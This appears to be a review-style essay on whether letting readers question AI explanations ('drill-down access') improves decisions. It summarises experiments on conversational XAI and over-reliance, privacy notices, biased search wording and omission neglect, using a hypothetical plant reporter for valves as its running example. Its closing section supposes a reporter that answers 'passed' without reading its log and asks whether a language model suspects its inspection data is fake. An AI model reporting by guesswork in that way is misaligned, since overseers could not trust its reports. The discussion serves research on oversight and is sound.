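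EMCEE is only a partial example of drill-down access. It worked from a description of the classifier and the explanation method, along with one example explanation, and did not run the classifier to answer questions. The human expert in the 2023 study likewise answered from general knowledge. Both could explain what a heatmap means, but some participants wanted to know more, such as how the classifier would label a picture if something blocked the most distinctive part of an animal, which would take a new computation to answer reliably.

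### Readers who bring their own goals

In the study by Mindlin and colleagues and the two by Zhang and colleagues, the researchers chose the participants' task, which was to predict a model's output or pick the best classifier, and prepared the explanations for that task. None of these experiments resembles the plant, where readers have different goals and the reporter may have no information about them.

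In the experiments, people with the same task needed different information because they started with different knowledge. One participant needed to hear what a deep learning model was, and another needed to hear that a heatmap did not measure temperature. Letting them ask questions was an effective way to find out what each lacked. It seems plausible that questions would also help when readers have different goals, but that is an extrapolation.

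Some of the methods would probably carry over better than others. A menu written for people who want to predict a model's output might have no option for someone who wants to know whether the training data included people like them. That reader could type the question instead, but they would have to think of it, and the system would have to be able to find the answer. The experiment with the clearest comparison used a menu, while the experiments with typed questions either supplied extra information or found no clear benefit over a static alternative.

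Bertrand and colleagues' review of 48 studies, *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (2023), also found mixed results for many kinds of interactive explanation. People found explanations more useful when they were interactive, and the joint performance of people and AI systems improved, but interaction took more time. Results on mental effort and overconfidence conflicted. The review also listed measuring learning among the areas researchers had neglected, so its support for interactive explanations rests more on ratings and joint performance than on what people understood afterwards.

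Mindlin, Beer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond one-shot explanations*, reviewed only systems that explain AI through dialogue. They narrowed 1,339 publications down to 15. They searched in February 2023, so they missed most of the experiments described above. Only one of the 15 studies evaluated its system with an objective task. In that 2018 study, people played a treasure-hunting game with a robot that could explain its decisions. The explanations did not significantly improve performance, and fewer than a third of participants felt a need to ask for one.

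Another of the 15 offers some evidence of what people ask when they have interests of their own. Its system recommended hotels and could explain its recommendations, but users were often more curious about the hotels than about how the recommender worked.

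## Whether asking questions improves decisions or only raises trust

A person can learn how a model works and still make no better decisions with its help. Suppose the plant's reporter advises an operator that a valve is sound, and the operator asks how it reached that conclusion. The answers may rightly reassure the operator if the valve is sound, but they may be just as plausible if it is faulty and lead the operator to drop a well-founded doubt. Following a system's wrong advice is called over-reliance.

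To measure over-reliance, researchers have to include some wrong advice and record what people thought before they saw it. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, did both. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.)

### Ten loan applications, three of them with wrong advice

He et al. asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications each. Each application listed eleven details, such as the applicant's income, the size of the loan and whether the applicant had a credit history. Participants first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers picked the applications so that the model was right about seven and wrong about three. It was highly confident in two of its three mistakes.

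Each participant belonged to one of five groups:

- The control group saw the prediction without any explanation.
- The dashboard group could open five kinds of explanation from a row of tabs.
- A third group got the same explanations in a chat window by choosing questions from buttons.
- A fourth group used a similar chat that also steered them towards the details they had relied on in their first decision, so that they would compare their reasons with the model's.
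- The last group typed questions in their own words to an agent built on the language model GPT-4, which chose a suitable explanation and described the result.

The explanations covered which details counted most towards a prediction, how a given detail affected predictions in general, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, what the model would predict for an altered application, and which steps led to the prediction.

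The main measure of over-reliance takes the cases in which a person's first decision was right and the advice was wrong, and gives the share in which the person kept that decision. Someone who was right at first on two of the three applications with wrong advice, then switched on one of them, would score 0.5. A companion measure takes the cases in which the first decision was wrong and the advice was right, and gives the share in which the person switched.

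| Group | Kept a right decision against wrong advice | Switched from a wrong decision to right advice | Final accuracy | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No explanation | 0.57 | 0.35 | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.29 | 0.50 | 65% | 34 |
| Rule-based chat | 0.23 | 0.60 | 67% | 52 |
| Rule-based chat with steering | 0.26 | 0.52 | 64% | 45 |
| Language-model agent | 0.11 | 0.48 | 63% | 62 |

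All four groups with explanations gave up right decisions significantly more often than the control group, and the language-model group did so significantly more often than the dashboard group. The dashboard and the two rule-based chats did not differ significantly from each other. The steering, which was meant to make people more critical, made no significant difference.

These scores are coarse, because nobody received more than three pieces of wrong advice. The result for the language-model agent is less secure than the others, because He and colleagues added that group as a follow-up after registering their plan for the other four.

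### Why accuracy stayed the same

Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and the published averages show why. A final decision that goes against the advice is right exactly when the advice was wrong. Final decisions matched the advice 74% of the time in the control group and 89% in the language-model group. Combining these figures with the accuracy scores gives the approximate number of times each group followed wrong advice and rejected right advice.

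On average, people without explanations accepted about 2.1 of the three wrong predictions and rejected about 1.7 of the seven right ones. People with the language-model agent accepted about 2.8 of the wrong predictions and rejected about 0.9 of the right ones. Because they accepted more predictions of both kinds, they made about 0.8 fewer mistakes on the right predictions and about 0.7 more on the wrong ones.

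The two kinds of mistake cost participants the same in this experiment, because every correct decision earned a £0.05 bonus. They would not cost the same at a plant that employs an operator to catch the reporter's errors. The control group caught an average of about 0.9 of the three errors and the language-model group about 0.2, so the plant would lose most of the error-catching it was paying for.

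Anyone who had accepted all ten predictions without reading a word of explanation would have scored 70%, which is higher than the average in any group. The language-model group spent 40 minutes longer on the study than the control group and still fell short of that. (Some of the extra time went on learning the interface, and the rule-based chats made people view at least two kinds of explanation before they could finish a conversation.)

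### What people felt they understood

He and colleagues write in their abstract that the conversational interface can produce better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. But their tests did not support the hypothesis that conversation would improve understanding, and participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the rule-based chats.

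The results for trust were similar. People with the dashboard or a rule-based chat rated the model as more understandable and predictable than the control group did, but the chats had no significant advantage over the dashboard. The groups did not differ significantly in how reliable they thought the model was or how much they said they trusted it.

As an objective measure, the researchers also compared the three details that each person named as most important to their decision with the details that had mattered most to the model. The language-model group matched the model significantly less well than the other three groups with explanations. This is surprising because its members had asked more often than people using the rule-based chats which details mattered most to the prediction. But the measure is imperfect, since someone who fully understood the model and disagreed with it would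 also score badly.

The language-model group followed wrong advice most often, yet reported slightly less trust than the other groups with explanations, although that difference was not significant. The claim that questions only raised trust is therefore not quite right. A developer who monitored trust ratings could easily have missed the over-reliance.

Ratings of understanding would have been a poor guide too. People who said the explanations had helped them understand which details mattered were more likely to agree with the model (a correlation of 0.25) and less likely to keep a right decision against wrong advice (−0.29), but they were no more accurate (0.05). People who matched the model's ranking more closely were more accurate (0.33), but they also kept fewer right decisions against wrong advice (−0.30). These correlations can't show that a feeling of understanding causes over-reliance,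 because people inclined to trust machines both gave higher ratings for understanding and agreed with the model more.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suspect that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do. Psychologists usually demonstrate it by asking people to rate how well they understand an everyday device, such as a zip, then to explain step by step how it works, and then to rate themselves again. The second rating tends to be lower, because trying to explain the device has exposed gaps they had not noticed.

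In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked for the same effect in explainable AI. People without technical training used explanations of single predictions to form a picture of the whole model. They rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined it.

The loan experiment did not include such a test, so the illusion is only one possible reason for the over-reliance. The explanations may also have given people little help in telling good advice from bad. They described how the model had reached its prediction, and the reasons given for a confident but wrong prediction may look as sensible as those for a correct one.

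Some participants also asked the language-model agent for its opinion, with questions such as "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?" If the agent based its reply on the model's prediction, the participant heard the same advice twice and may have counted it as two pieces of evidence. Tiredness could also have contributed, since this group took more than an hour on average.

Whatever the cause, most of the effect did not require a conversation. The drop from 0.57 to 0.29 came with the dashboard and made up about 60% of the total drop from the control group to the language-model group.

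### Comparisons with static explanations

No group in the loan experiment received a fixed explanation. The control group had no explanation, and the dashboard group could already choose what to open. The experiment therefore can't show whether a fixed explanation would have caused just as much over-reliance.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, compared static and interactive explanations in three tasks, with 1,296 online workers for each. People predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial in the first task, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years in the second, and someone's profession from a short biography in the third. The static explanation used colour to mark the details or words that had influenced the model's prediction. The interactive version also let people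 change a detail, such as the defendant's age, or delete words from the biography, and see whether the prediction changed.

Half the test cases were "out of distribution", meaning they differed from the cases the model had learned from. For the first task, the researchers trained the model only on defendants aged 25 or over, then included younger ones in the test. Its accuracy was 68.4% for the older defendants but only 55.0% for the younger ones, when guessing would give 50%. One might expect questions to help most here, since a user who varied the defendant's age might notice that the model was handling young people badly.

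But interactive explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the tasks, for familiar or unfamiliar cases, nor did they significantly reduce agreement with wrong predictions. Liu and colleagues assigned 216 people to each of six combinations of training and assistance, a sample they calculated would give a 95% chance of detecting even a small overall difference. The lack of a benefit is therefore more informative here than in the small chat experiments.

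In both defendant tasks, people were still more likely to call the assistance useful when it was interactive. They also took longer, about 12 minutes compared with 7 for those who never used the interactive version.

What people chose to look at may explain part of this. When the researchers asked which details had influenced their decisions, people who had used the interactive version were more likely to name age and type of offence in the first task, and race and sex in the second. In the first task they were less likely to name previous convictions, which was one of the three best predictors. Liu and colleagues suggest that interaction may reinforce biases people already have. That would make sense if people mostly try out the details they already suspect, much as an operator who thinks only about valves never asks about a sensor. (In the second task race really was one of the best predictors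 in the data, so naming it was not always a mistake.)

Other people did not know what to try. In a pilot with 15 participants, some ignored the interactive controls and others played with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." The researchers added a video with an example before the main experiment.

Questioning the model also had little room to improve decisions in the defendant tasks, because the model was not much better than people at predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again. Without help, people were right about 60% of the time on familiar cases and 55% on unfamiliar ones.

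Experts did no better when they could interact with a program on a task in which the answer was visible. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) asked 18 machine-learning experts to accept or reject a program's identifications of birds. The program divides a photograph into a grid of 49 squares and compares them with squares from labelled photographs. In the interactive version, the experts could select the squares the program should use, such as the beak, and run it again.

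Across 1,400 decisions, accuracy was 72.68% with the static explanation and 73.57% with the interactive one. People rejected the program's wrong answers about 60% of the time with the static explanation and 59% with the interactive one. This study is much smaller than the one by Liu and colleagues. If the 70 batches of decisions are treated as independent, the true effect on accuracy could plausibly be from about 5 percentage points worse to 7 points better. Nguyen and colleagues point out that most of the birds were well centred and clearly visible, so there was often little to gain by directing the program to a different part of the picture.

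When people ran the program again, they were more likely to accept its first answer if the second run repeated it, whether or not that answer was right. When the first answer was wrong, they correctly rejected it only 53% of the time if the program repeated it, compared with 65% if the second run produced the right species. When the first answer was right, they accepted it 91% of the time if the program repeated it and 75% if it did not. They seem to have treated repetition as a sign that the answer was right. An operator who asks the reporter "Are you sure?" and gets the same reply may make the same mistake if both replies come from the same faulty record.

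Few studies have directly compared static explanations with dialogue. In *Interactive XAI and Appropriate Reliance*, Lomo and Singh (2025) proposed a comparison using a deception-detection task, and expected dialogue to help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Lomo, Singh and Ray (2026) are more cautious in *Interactive XAI in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*. They suggest that a system that explains itself in natural language may seem more human and so persuade people without its designers intending it to. They describe an experiment in which 100 people judge hotel reviews. Neither paper's abstract reports results.

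The wider literature on explanations is mixed as well. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li, Peters and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 user experiments on static and interactive explanations. Only a small share measured how well people performed the task. Some of those found that explanations improved performance, while others found no benefit or some harm, which the experimenters attributed to causes such as information overload and confirmation bias. Reinhard and colleagues add that researchers often overlook whether users can detect a system's errors.

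In one experiment in the review, people with too much information failed to spot a model's mistakes even when they could predict its behaviour. Several studies of conversational explanations tested understanding by whether people could predict a model's output. Correct predictions may therefore be a poor guide to whether someone will notice bad advice. In another experiment, explanations of what would have to change to reverse a prediction reduced over-reliance among both experts and laypeople. This suggests that the content of an explanation can affect how much people rely on a model, whether or not they have to ask for it.

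### Accepting advice and consulting a record

Supporters of drill-down access can reply that these experiments didn't test it. The loan, defendant, biography and bird studies all gave people a prediction to agree or disagree with, but someone who consults a record for their own purposes may not want one. Liu and colleagues limited their study to tasks in which a person makes "a simple categorical prediction".

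The participants also had nothing to look up, because the loan application, defendant's details, biography or photograph of the bird was on the screen from the start. Questions could only reveal how the model had used that information. By contrast, an operator who has read "99% of valves pass" and asks about valve 613 learns a new fact, which is enough to change the decision. An explanation of a loan prediction changes the right decision only if it exposes a flaw in the model's reasoning, and the participant has to recognise the flaw.

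This argument is good for a program that looks up a test result and returns it, because the operator gets "fail" and decides what to do. It is weaker for a reporter that writes its own answers, because an operator can easily ask "Is it safe to open the line?" The answer to that question is advice, much like the prediction in the loan experiment. The participants who asked the language-model agent whether an applicant was creditworthy were also asking for advice, although the researchers had built the agent to explain predictions.

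The loan participants had read the whole application and made a decision before they saw any advice, and many of them still gave up a right answer. An operator who looks up a fact, such as whether valve 613 passed, usually has no earlier judgement to compare with the reply, and so has even less reason to question a wrong one.

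## Whether readers open the details and notice what is absent

Most of the experiments described so far gave people a task and showed them explanations or questions, but nobody makes the operator at the plant look beyond "99% of valves pass". However good its answers are, drill-down access will do little for readers who don't open the details, who ask only questions that fit what they already believe, or who don't notice that anything is missing. Researchers have tested each of these possibilities, mostly in settings unrelated to robots.

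### Readers who stop at the first page

Layered privacy notices are an everyday example of letting readers open more detail in layers prepared in advance. A company summarizes its privacy policy on one screen under standard headings and links to the full text. Privacy regulators in Europe and Australia supported the format.

*A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* (McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, 2009) tested this with 749 internet users. Each person answered questions about one version of a privacy policy from one of six companies, with the company renamed "Acme". The version was either the ordinary prose policy, a layered notice, or a Privacy Finder report, which software writes in standard wording from codes the company supplies.

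The hardest question was whether the policy allowed Acme to use a customer's phone number for telemarketing. Among people with a layered notice, 28% answered correctly, compared with 39% of those with the prose policy and 61% of those with the Privacy Finder report. Guessing among the three possible answers would have given about 33%.

The evidence for a gap between layered notices and prose is weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested layered notices for only three of the six companies, two that had their own and one for which the researchers wrote a notice. For those three, about 35% of people with the prose policy answered correctly, and the remaining difference of 7 percentage points could easily be chance. An easier question, whether the company used cookies, gives better evidence. All six companies did, and every full policy mentioned cookies explicitly. For the same three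 companies, about 95% of people with the prose policy answered correctly, compared with 78% of people with the layered notice. One layered notice mentioned only that users could turn cookies off in their browser, and 69% of its readers answered correctly.

McDonald and colleagues concluded that few people went past the first page. They inferred this from wrong answers and did not record clicks, so some readers may have opened the full policy and missed the relevant line. But in earlier tests the researchers had noticed that people rarely expanded the details in Privacy Finder reports. For this study they put the whole report on a single page, which may partly explain why it did well.

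The researchers had given people the question, so those who made these mistakes can't have been unaware of it. Many seem to have answered from the summary, although the full policy was one click away. They also finished sooner than people with the prose policy, and rated their policy as easier to understand than most.

Readers' answers depended heavily on what the designers put on the first page. When one layered notice described there how to opt out of marketing emails, 92% of readers correctly answered that the company offered a link for this. Another notice had only a link labelled "Web form", whose purpose readers could learn only by clicking it, and 18% answered correctly. Privacy Finder did best on telemarketing because its designers had decided in advance that readers would care about it, and its format requires every company to state whether it telemarkets.

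Google now puts an AI-written summary, with links to its sources, above many search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed 68,879 Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 American adults who had agreed to let an app track their browsing. About 18% of the searches produced a summary, typically 67 words long.

| What people did next | With an AI summary | Without one |
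|---|---:|---:|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source linked in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

On about 91% of visits to a page with a summary, people opened neither a source nor a result. They may not have missed anything they needed, since someone who wants the boiling point of water has no reason to read further. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference from pages without them. Google produced summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words, and a short answer may be more likely to settle a question than another kind of search. Pew Research Center collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, so some people may have seen a different page. Still, people opened a source cited in the summary on just 1% of visits, which is a warning to designers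 who expect a link to the evidence to be enough.

Neither study involved a decision that could go badly wrong for the reader. An operator who is about to open a line has more reason to check than someone reading a privacy policy for a chance to win a gift certificate. But an operator who opens lines every day without trouble may gradually stop checking, and neither study followed people long enough to show whether that happens.

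### Questions that lean towards an answer

People who do ask questions often word them to fit what they already think. An operator who believes valve 613 is sound might type "When did valve 613 last pass?", while one who distrusts it might type "Has valve 613 ever failed?" An honest reporter could answer "this morning" to the first and "yes, in March" to the second, leaving both operators more confident in their original view.

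*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 experiments, with 9,906 participants, on how people search for information. In one, 713 people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, rated how healthy they thought it was, and wrote a search term to find out more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated whether each term leaned towards risks or benefits. People who rated the item healthier tended to write terms that leaned towards benefits (a correlation of 0.34). Only 8% said they had chosen their words to confirm what they believed, and excluding them hardly changed the result.

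On topics the researchers chose, such as gas prices and nuclear energy, the correlations were weaker, between 0.13 and 0.24. The share of search terms that leaned either way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of the coronavirus.

A one-sided question can still influence the person who asks it. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 346 Dutch students to search Google for either the health benefits or the health risks of caffeine, then offered them an energy drink to take home. Of those who searched for benefits, 52% took the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks. ChatGPT's answers had a similar effect on opinions about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, even though the answers also acknowledged the other side.

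In a small experiment with 130 people, a second search did not correct one-sided results, as it would have if people had noticed the one-sidedness. The correlation between people's beliefs before and after searching was 0.58 with one search and 0.73 with two. The difference could be chance, but it is no evidence that the second search helped. Asking people beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite search worked better, roughly halving the effect of the search term that the researchers had assigned.

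Changing the results worked without any effort from the user. In the last experiment, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects thinking. One version had instructions to give the most relevant answer, and the other to cover several perspectives in the same number of words. People who got the broader answer had more favourable views of older people's thinking afterwards, and found the answer just as useful and relevant.

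These experiments measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. Search wording is also only a modest part of why people keep their opinions. When Leung and Urminsky gave everyone balanced results about caffeine, people's earlier beliefs still strongly predicted their beliefs after the search, though less strongly than when they used their own search terms.

At the plant, the effect would depend on how operators look up the details. When an operator enters "613" to get the latest result, their assumptions don't affect what they see, because the program returns the same entry to everyone. The problem arises when the operator asks an open question and the reporter has to choose which parts of the record are relevant. A reporter that chooses whatever best matches the question's wording would repeat the operator's assumption back to them.

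### A list with branches missing

As suggested in an earlier section, a summary could list the kinds of information in the record to give readers something to ask about. Such a list helps readers ask about the items it includes. Older studies tested whether people notice what a list leaves out.

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for a car that won't start. It had branches for causes such as the battery, the ignition and the fuel system, and a last branch for "all other problems". People estimated how many cases out of 100 belonged under each branch. Some saw the whole tree, while others saw a version with several branches removed.

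The last branch, "all other problems", makes it possible to measure whether people notice what is missing. Suppose people with the full tree put 10 cases there and 40 under the three branches that the researchers remove for the second group. People with the shorter tree should put all 50 under "all other problems", since the removed causes still occur. If they put only 20 there, they have wrongly assigned the other 30 to the causes they can see.

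Fischhoff and colleagues reported that people were quite insensitive to what the tree left out. The researchers also tested experienced mechanics, who had certainly heard of every cause on the full tree. This makes the finding more troubling for drill-down access than if people had simply not known the causes. A mechanic could have asked or answered questions about the missing branches, but the diagram gave them no reason to think of those branches.

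People in the experiment could not ask for more detail. In a real system, they could open "all other problems" and find the missing branches there. But whether they think it is worth opening depends largely on how much they expect to find. A reader who expects 20 cases when there are 50 will open it less often than they should.

Menus of questions have the same problem. In a 2024 experiment by Mindlin and colleagues, a menu of seven kinds of question helped people understand an income model. People using the menu had little reason to wonder about anything it left out, such as whether the data behind the model was out of date.

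### Half the facts and the same confidence

*The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) tested whether people who have only part of the story feel that something is missing. The 1,261 American participants all read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up, and recommended whether it should merge with another school or stay separate.

The control group's article made seven points: three for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral. A second group read only the points for merging and the neutral one, and a third read only the points for staying separate and the neutral one. Neither of these groups was told that there was more to read.

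In the control group, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of people who had read only the case for merging and about 23% of those who had read only the case against. Yet people who had read four points rated their information as just as adequate as people who had read seven did, and felt just as competent to decide. They were also slightly more confident in their recommendation, at 71 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65 for the control group.

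The main rating is an imperfect measure of whether people felt they had enough information, because it also covered how relevant and trustworthy the article seemed. But separate questions gave similar results. People in every group averaged about two-thirds of the way up the scale for how well they understood the key details, and about halfway for whether they still had questions.

The participants had some questions, and on average they rated their curiosity about a second article at 70 out of 100. But their answers didn't reflect how much they were missing. A reader who feels about equally well informed after half the facts and after all of them can't use that feeling to decide when to stop asking questions.

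Gehlbach and colleagues then gave some of the people with one-sided articles a second article containing the missing points. The researchers had expected people to keep their first opinions, but about a third of this group changed their recommendation, and afterwards the group favoured merging about as often as the control group. Their confidence also fell slightly, from 71 to 67. People made good use of the missing facts once they had them, which supports the hope behind drill-down access. But the researchers supplied the second article, so the experiment didn't test whether people would think to ask for it.

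A short report might make people less inclined to look further. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (2026) describes two experiments in which people matched symptoms to illnesses, some of them after reading brief background information. The brief background made people substantially overconfident, which affected how willing they were to seek more information. When everyone had to go through all the available information, people who had read the brief background were less accurate than those who had read a longer version or none at all. When people could stop whenever they liked, that difference disappeared. The symptoms were ambiguous (a cough could mean a cold, influenza or COVID-19), so accuracy may be a poor measure of how much the overconfidence harmed their decisions.

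### How people read silence

In theory, a suspicious reader can work out what a report omits by treating silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a two-player game. The first player saw a secret number and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The second player then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the first earned more if the guess was high.

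By the unravelling argument, guessers should have inferred a low number whenever the other player revealed nothing. Players did tend to reveal high numbers and withhold low ones, but guessers were not suspicious enough of silence and, without repeated feedback on their guesses, tended to guess too high.

These conditions were nearly ideal for making the guessers suspicious. They knew that there was a number, that the other player had seen it, and that this player wanted them to guess high. The operator at valve 800 has none of these clues about the change of sensor, and gets little feedback because most of the valves that the new sensor passes may be sound.

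### Answers that people read into an explanation

The gaps so far have been omitted facts. Readers can also use an accurate explanation to answer a question outside its scope, without noticing that it can't support the answer. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi examined how this happens and whether access to more information corrects it.

They first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning, for 70 to 90 minutes each. The interviews were about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit, using six details about the applicant. An applicant called Alex had scored 31. Participants studied three explanations of this score, one at a time:

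- a contribution chart, which showed how much each detail had raised or lowered the score
- the smallest set of changes that would have produced a different outcome
- response curves, which showed how the score would change if one detail varied and the others stayed the same

After each explanation, the researchers asked participants to answer the same four questions using only what was displayed. No explanation contained the answers to all four. The table shows which questions could be answered from each explanation, and how many of the nine participants gave an answer that the explanation did not support.

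| Question about Alex | Contribution chart | Smallest changes | Response curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three details mattered most? | Can answer | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Did the current value of a detail help or hurt? | Can answer | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | Can answer |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 of 9 | Can answer | Can answer |

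All nine participants judged importance from the shape of the response curves. One reasoned that on-time payment must have affected the score most because it had the steepest curve. But a steep curve only shows that changing Alex's payment record would change the score a lot. If Alex pays on time about as often as a typical applicant, the payment record may have contributed almost nothing to the score of 31.

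The participants generally read the explanations correctly when the answer was there. When it was not, they filled the gap with an assumption about how the explanation worked. The researchers call these "leaky explanations", because a correct reading depends on details that the explanation hides. (The paper adds that participants rarely concluded that the information was unavailable. The table is less uniform than that, with 34 unsupported inferences out of a possible 63.)

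The operator at valve 800 makes the same kind of mistake by assuming that a "pass" means the valve is tight enough for the line.

### Why a dashboard and a chat did not correct them

The researchers then showed participants all three explanations together on a dashboard. Between them, the explanations contained the answer to every question, so participants could have switched to whichever one a question required.

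Participants often settled on one explanation they found intuitive and used it for everything. They treated the other explanations as confirmation when they seemed to agree with it and ignored them when they did not. One participant had ranked the details by the shape of the curves, found a similar ranking in the contribution chart, and took this as proof that reading importance from curves was valid. The extra information made this misreading harder to correct. Another participant could not make sense of the contribution chart and relied on the curves alone.

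Participants could then type questions to a chat system that, like TalkToModel, used a language model to interpret each question and a program to compute the answer. This setup is close to what supporters of drill-down access recommend.

Participants got the right information more easily, but often kept their original misreading. One still thought the details in the smallest set of changes were the "important" ones after reading the contribution chart. The chat had answered the participant's question without mentioning that the first explanation could not be used to answer it, so nothing prompted the participant to reconsider.

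Nine interviews can show that this happens, but not how often. The researchers also assessed whether people understood what each explanation could show. Someone might leave the chat with the right answer about Alex but still misunderstand the curves. That may be good enough for a single decision, but the person will misread the curves again with the next applicant and may not think to ask.

### Telling people what an explanation cannot show

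The researchers designed a chat system to correct this. When a user types a question, the system works out what the user wants to know and checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer it. If it can, the system answers. Otherwise, the system tells the user why that explanation can't answer the question and brings up one that can. The design draws on research in education, where correcting a misconception works better if the teacher both explains what is wrong with it and supplies an alternative.

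To find out how much each part of the system helped, researchers ran an online experiment with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Half the participants studied contribution charts and half studied response curves. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions. The first was the explanation alone, with a brief note on what it showed. The second added a chat that told users when their question went beyond the explanation, and why. The third was the full system, which also produced an explanation that could answer the question.

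Everyone studied two sample applicants and then, without the chat, took a test on two new ones. Six of the ten questions were out of scope, so the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people chose that answer.

| Version | Contribution chart | Response curves |
|---|---:|---:|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chat that disclosed the explanation's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
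| Chat that disclosed the limits and added a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

With the explanation alone, people recognised fewer than two of the six out-of-scope questions on average, and with response curves only about one. These results may overstate how well people notice what is absent, because every question included "cannot tell" as a choice, and readers outside a test aren't given that option.

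Disclosing the limits helped with both kinds of explanation, and adding an explanation that could answer the question helped further. All these differences were statistically significant. The second gain is a little surprising because the added explanation contains nothing about the limits of the first. The researchers suggest that seeing the two side by side makes those limits clearer.

One might suspect that the chats had simply taught people to choose "cannot tell" more often. If so, people should have done worse on the four questions that the explanation could answer. They did better on these with the full system, rising from 67.6% to 80.4% with the contribution chart and by a similar amount with the curves. They seem to have learned to tell the two kinds of question apart. (The published overall scores for the contribution chart are four or five points higher than the separate scores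 imply for two of the three versions, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

The improvement also lasted at least a few minutes beyond the conversation, since people took the test on their own and about applicants they had not discussed. But even with the full system, they missed more than a third of the out-of-scope questions, although they had just been practising on the same kind of explanation.

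Some of the benefit may have come from the extra time people spent. The two groups that had a chat took about 16 minutes to finish the study, compared with about 10 for people who had only the explanation. Time is less likely to explain the difference between the two chats, because people spent similar amounts of time on them (6.4 and 7.4 minutes).

The experiment also left out the most informative comparison, a group with an ordinary chat that would have brought up a suitable explanation without mentioning the limits of the first. *Explanation Navigator* justifies this by pointing to the interviews, in which such a chat had not reliably corrected people. But that evidence comes from nine people who had already committed to an answer aloud. So the experiment can't show how much of the full system's gain depends on disclosing limits, and how much an ordinary chat would have achieved alone.

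No group got a fixed list of what its explanation could not show, either. The researchers argue that a full list would burden readers, who would have to work out which items mattered to them. That is plausible, but they did not test it. A short list of the most common misreadings would also take much less work to build than a chat system.

People with the contribution chart rated it as less detailed when the chat disclosed its limits, although the chart was the same. Adding a suitable explanation reversed this. These shifts in ratings are another reason not to judge designs by them alone.

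### What people asked when they had to

The questions people typed into the chat in this experiment give some idea of what readers want to know when they can ask anything. *Explanation Navigator* reports that 77.5% of them went beyond what the explanation on screen could answer. Of those questions, the most common among people shown the response curves was which detail mattered most. A language model sorted the questions, and the researchers treat the figure as exploratory.

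People asked about more than what was on the screen, but they may not have recognised that the explanation they had couldn't answer their questions. Their questions therefore don't necessarily refute the objection that readers can't ask about what they don't know is missing. Someone who looks at a set of curves and types "Which factor matters most?" may think the curves already show the answer and want help finding it. The test results suggest that many people thought so, since most of those who had only the curves answered that kind of question as if the curves contained the answer.

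Participants also had to ask at least five questions for each of the two sample applicants, or ten in total. On average, they asked 11.4 with one chat and 12.1 with the other, little more than the minimum, much as readers of privacy notices had gone little further than the first page. The experiment therefore shows what people ask when they have to, but not how many would have asked anything if they could have gone straight to the test.

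As in the conversations about heatmaps, a question can still reveal a false belief. The full system uses this by comparing what the user wants to know with what the explanation can support. It needs no information about the user's job or plans, so to that extent the result supports the view that questions can replace knowledge of the reader's goals.

But the system needs a description of each explanation's limits. The researchers wrote these descriptions themselves and included the misreadings that had come up in the interviews. That is manageable for a few explanation methods whose limits are the same for every applicant. But a plant's record may contain thousands of entries, and the limits of a word like "pass" can change mid-morning when a technician replaces a sensor.

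The correction also depends on the reader asking a question that the test cannot answer. Suppose the plant's designers had recorded that a pass from the new sensor rules out only leaks of 10 millilitres a minute or more. If the operator asked "Does valve 800 leak less than 5 millilitres a minute?", the system would reply that the test could not show this. If the operator asked "Did valve 800 pass?", the system would answer "yes", because that question is within the test's scope.

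## Whether the answers reflect the underlying state

Drill-down access relies on the answers coming from the underlying state. At the plant, a reporter that ignored the log and answered "passed" for every valve would still be right 99% of the time.

To check whether the reporter is reading the log or guessing, the plant could copy the log, change the results for half the valves at random and ask the same questions again. If the reporter is guessing, its answers would not change with the log. Language models need a similar test, but editing one belief in a list of activations is harder than editing one entry in a table.

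Answers about a machine's state can come from a program that runs on the log or the model (computed answers), from a second model trained to answer questions about the first one's activations (decoded answers), or from the machine's account of itself (reported answers).

### Answers that a program computes

A program can answer a question by looking up valve 613 in the record or, as TalkToModel does, by rerunning a model with one input changed. The accuracy of the answer then depends on the record and the code, and an engineer can check both.

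Someone has to specify which calculation answers the question, and this can be difficult. "What would the model predict if glucose were 50?" describes a calculation, but "Does the language model suspect that this inspection data is fake?" doesn't, because none of the activations is labeled "suspicion".

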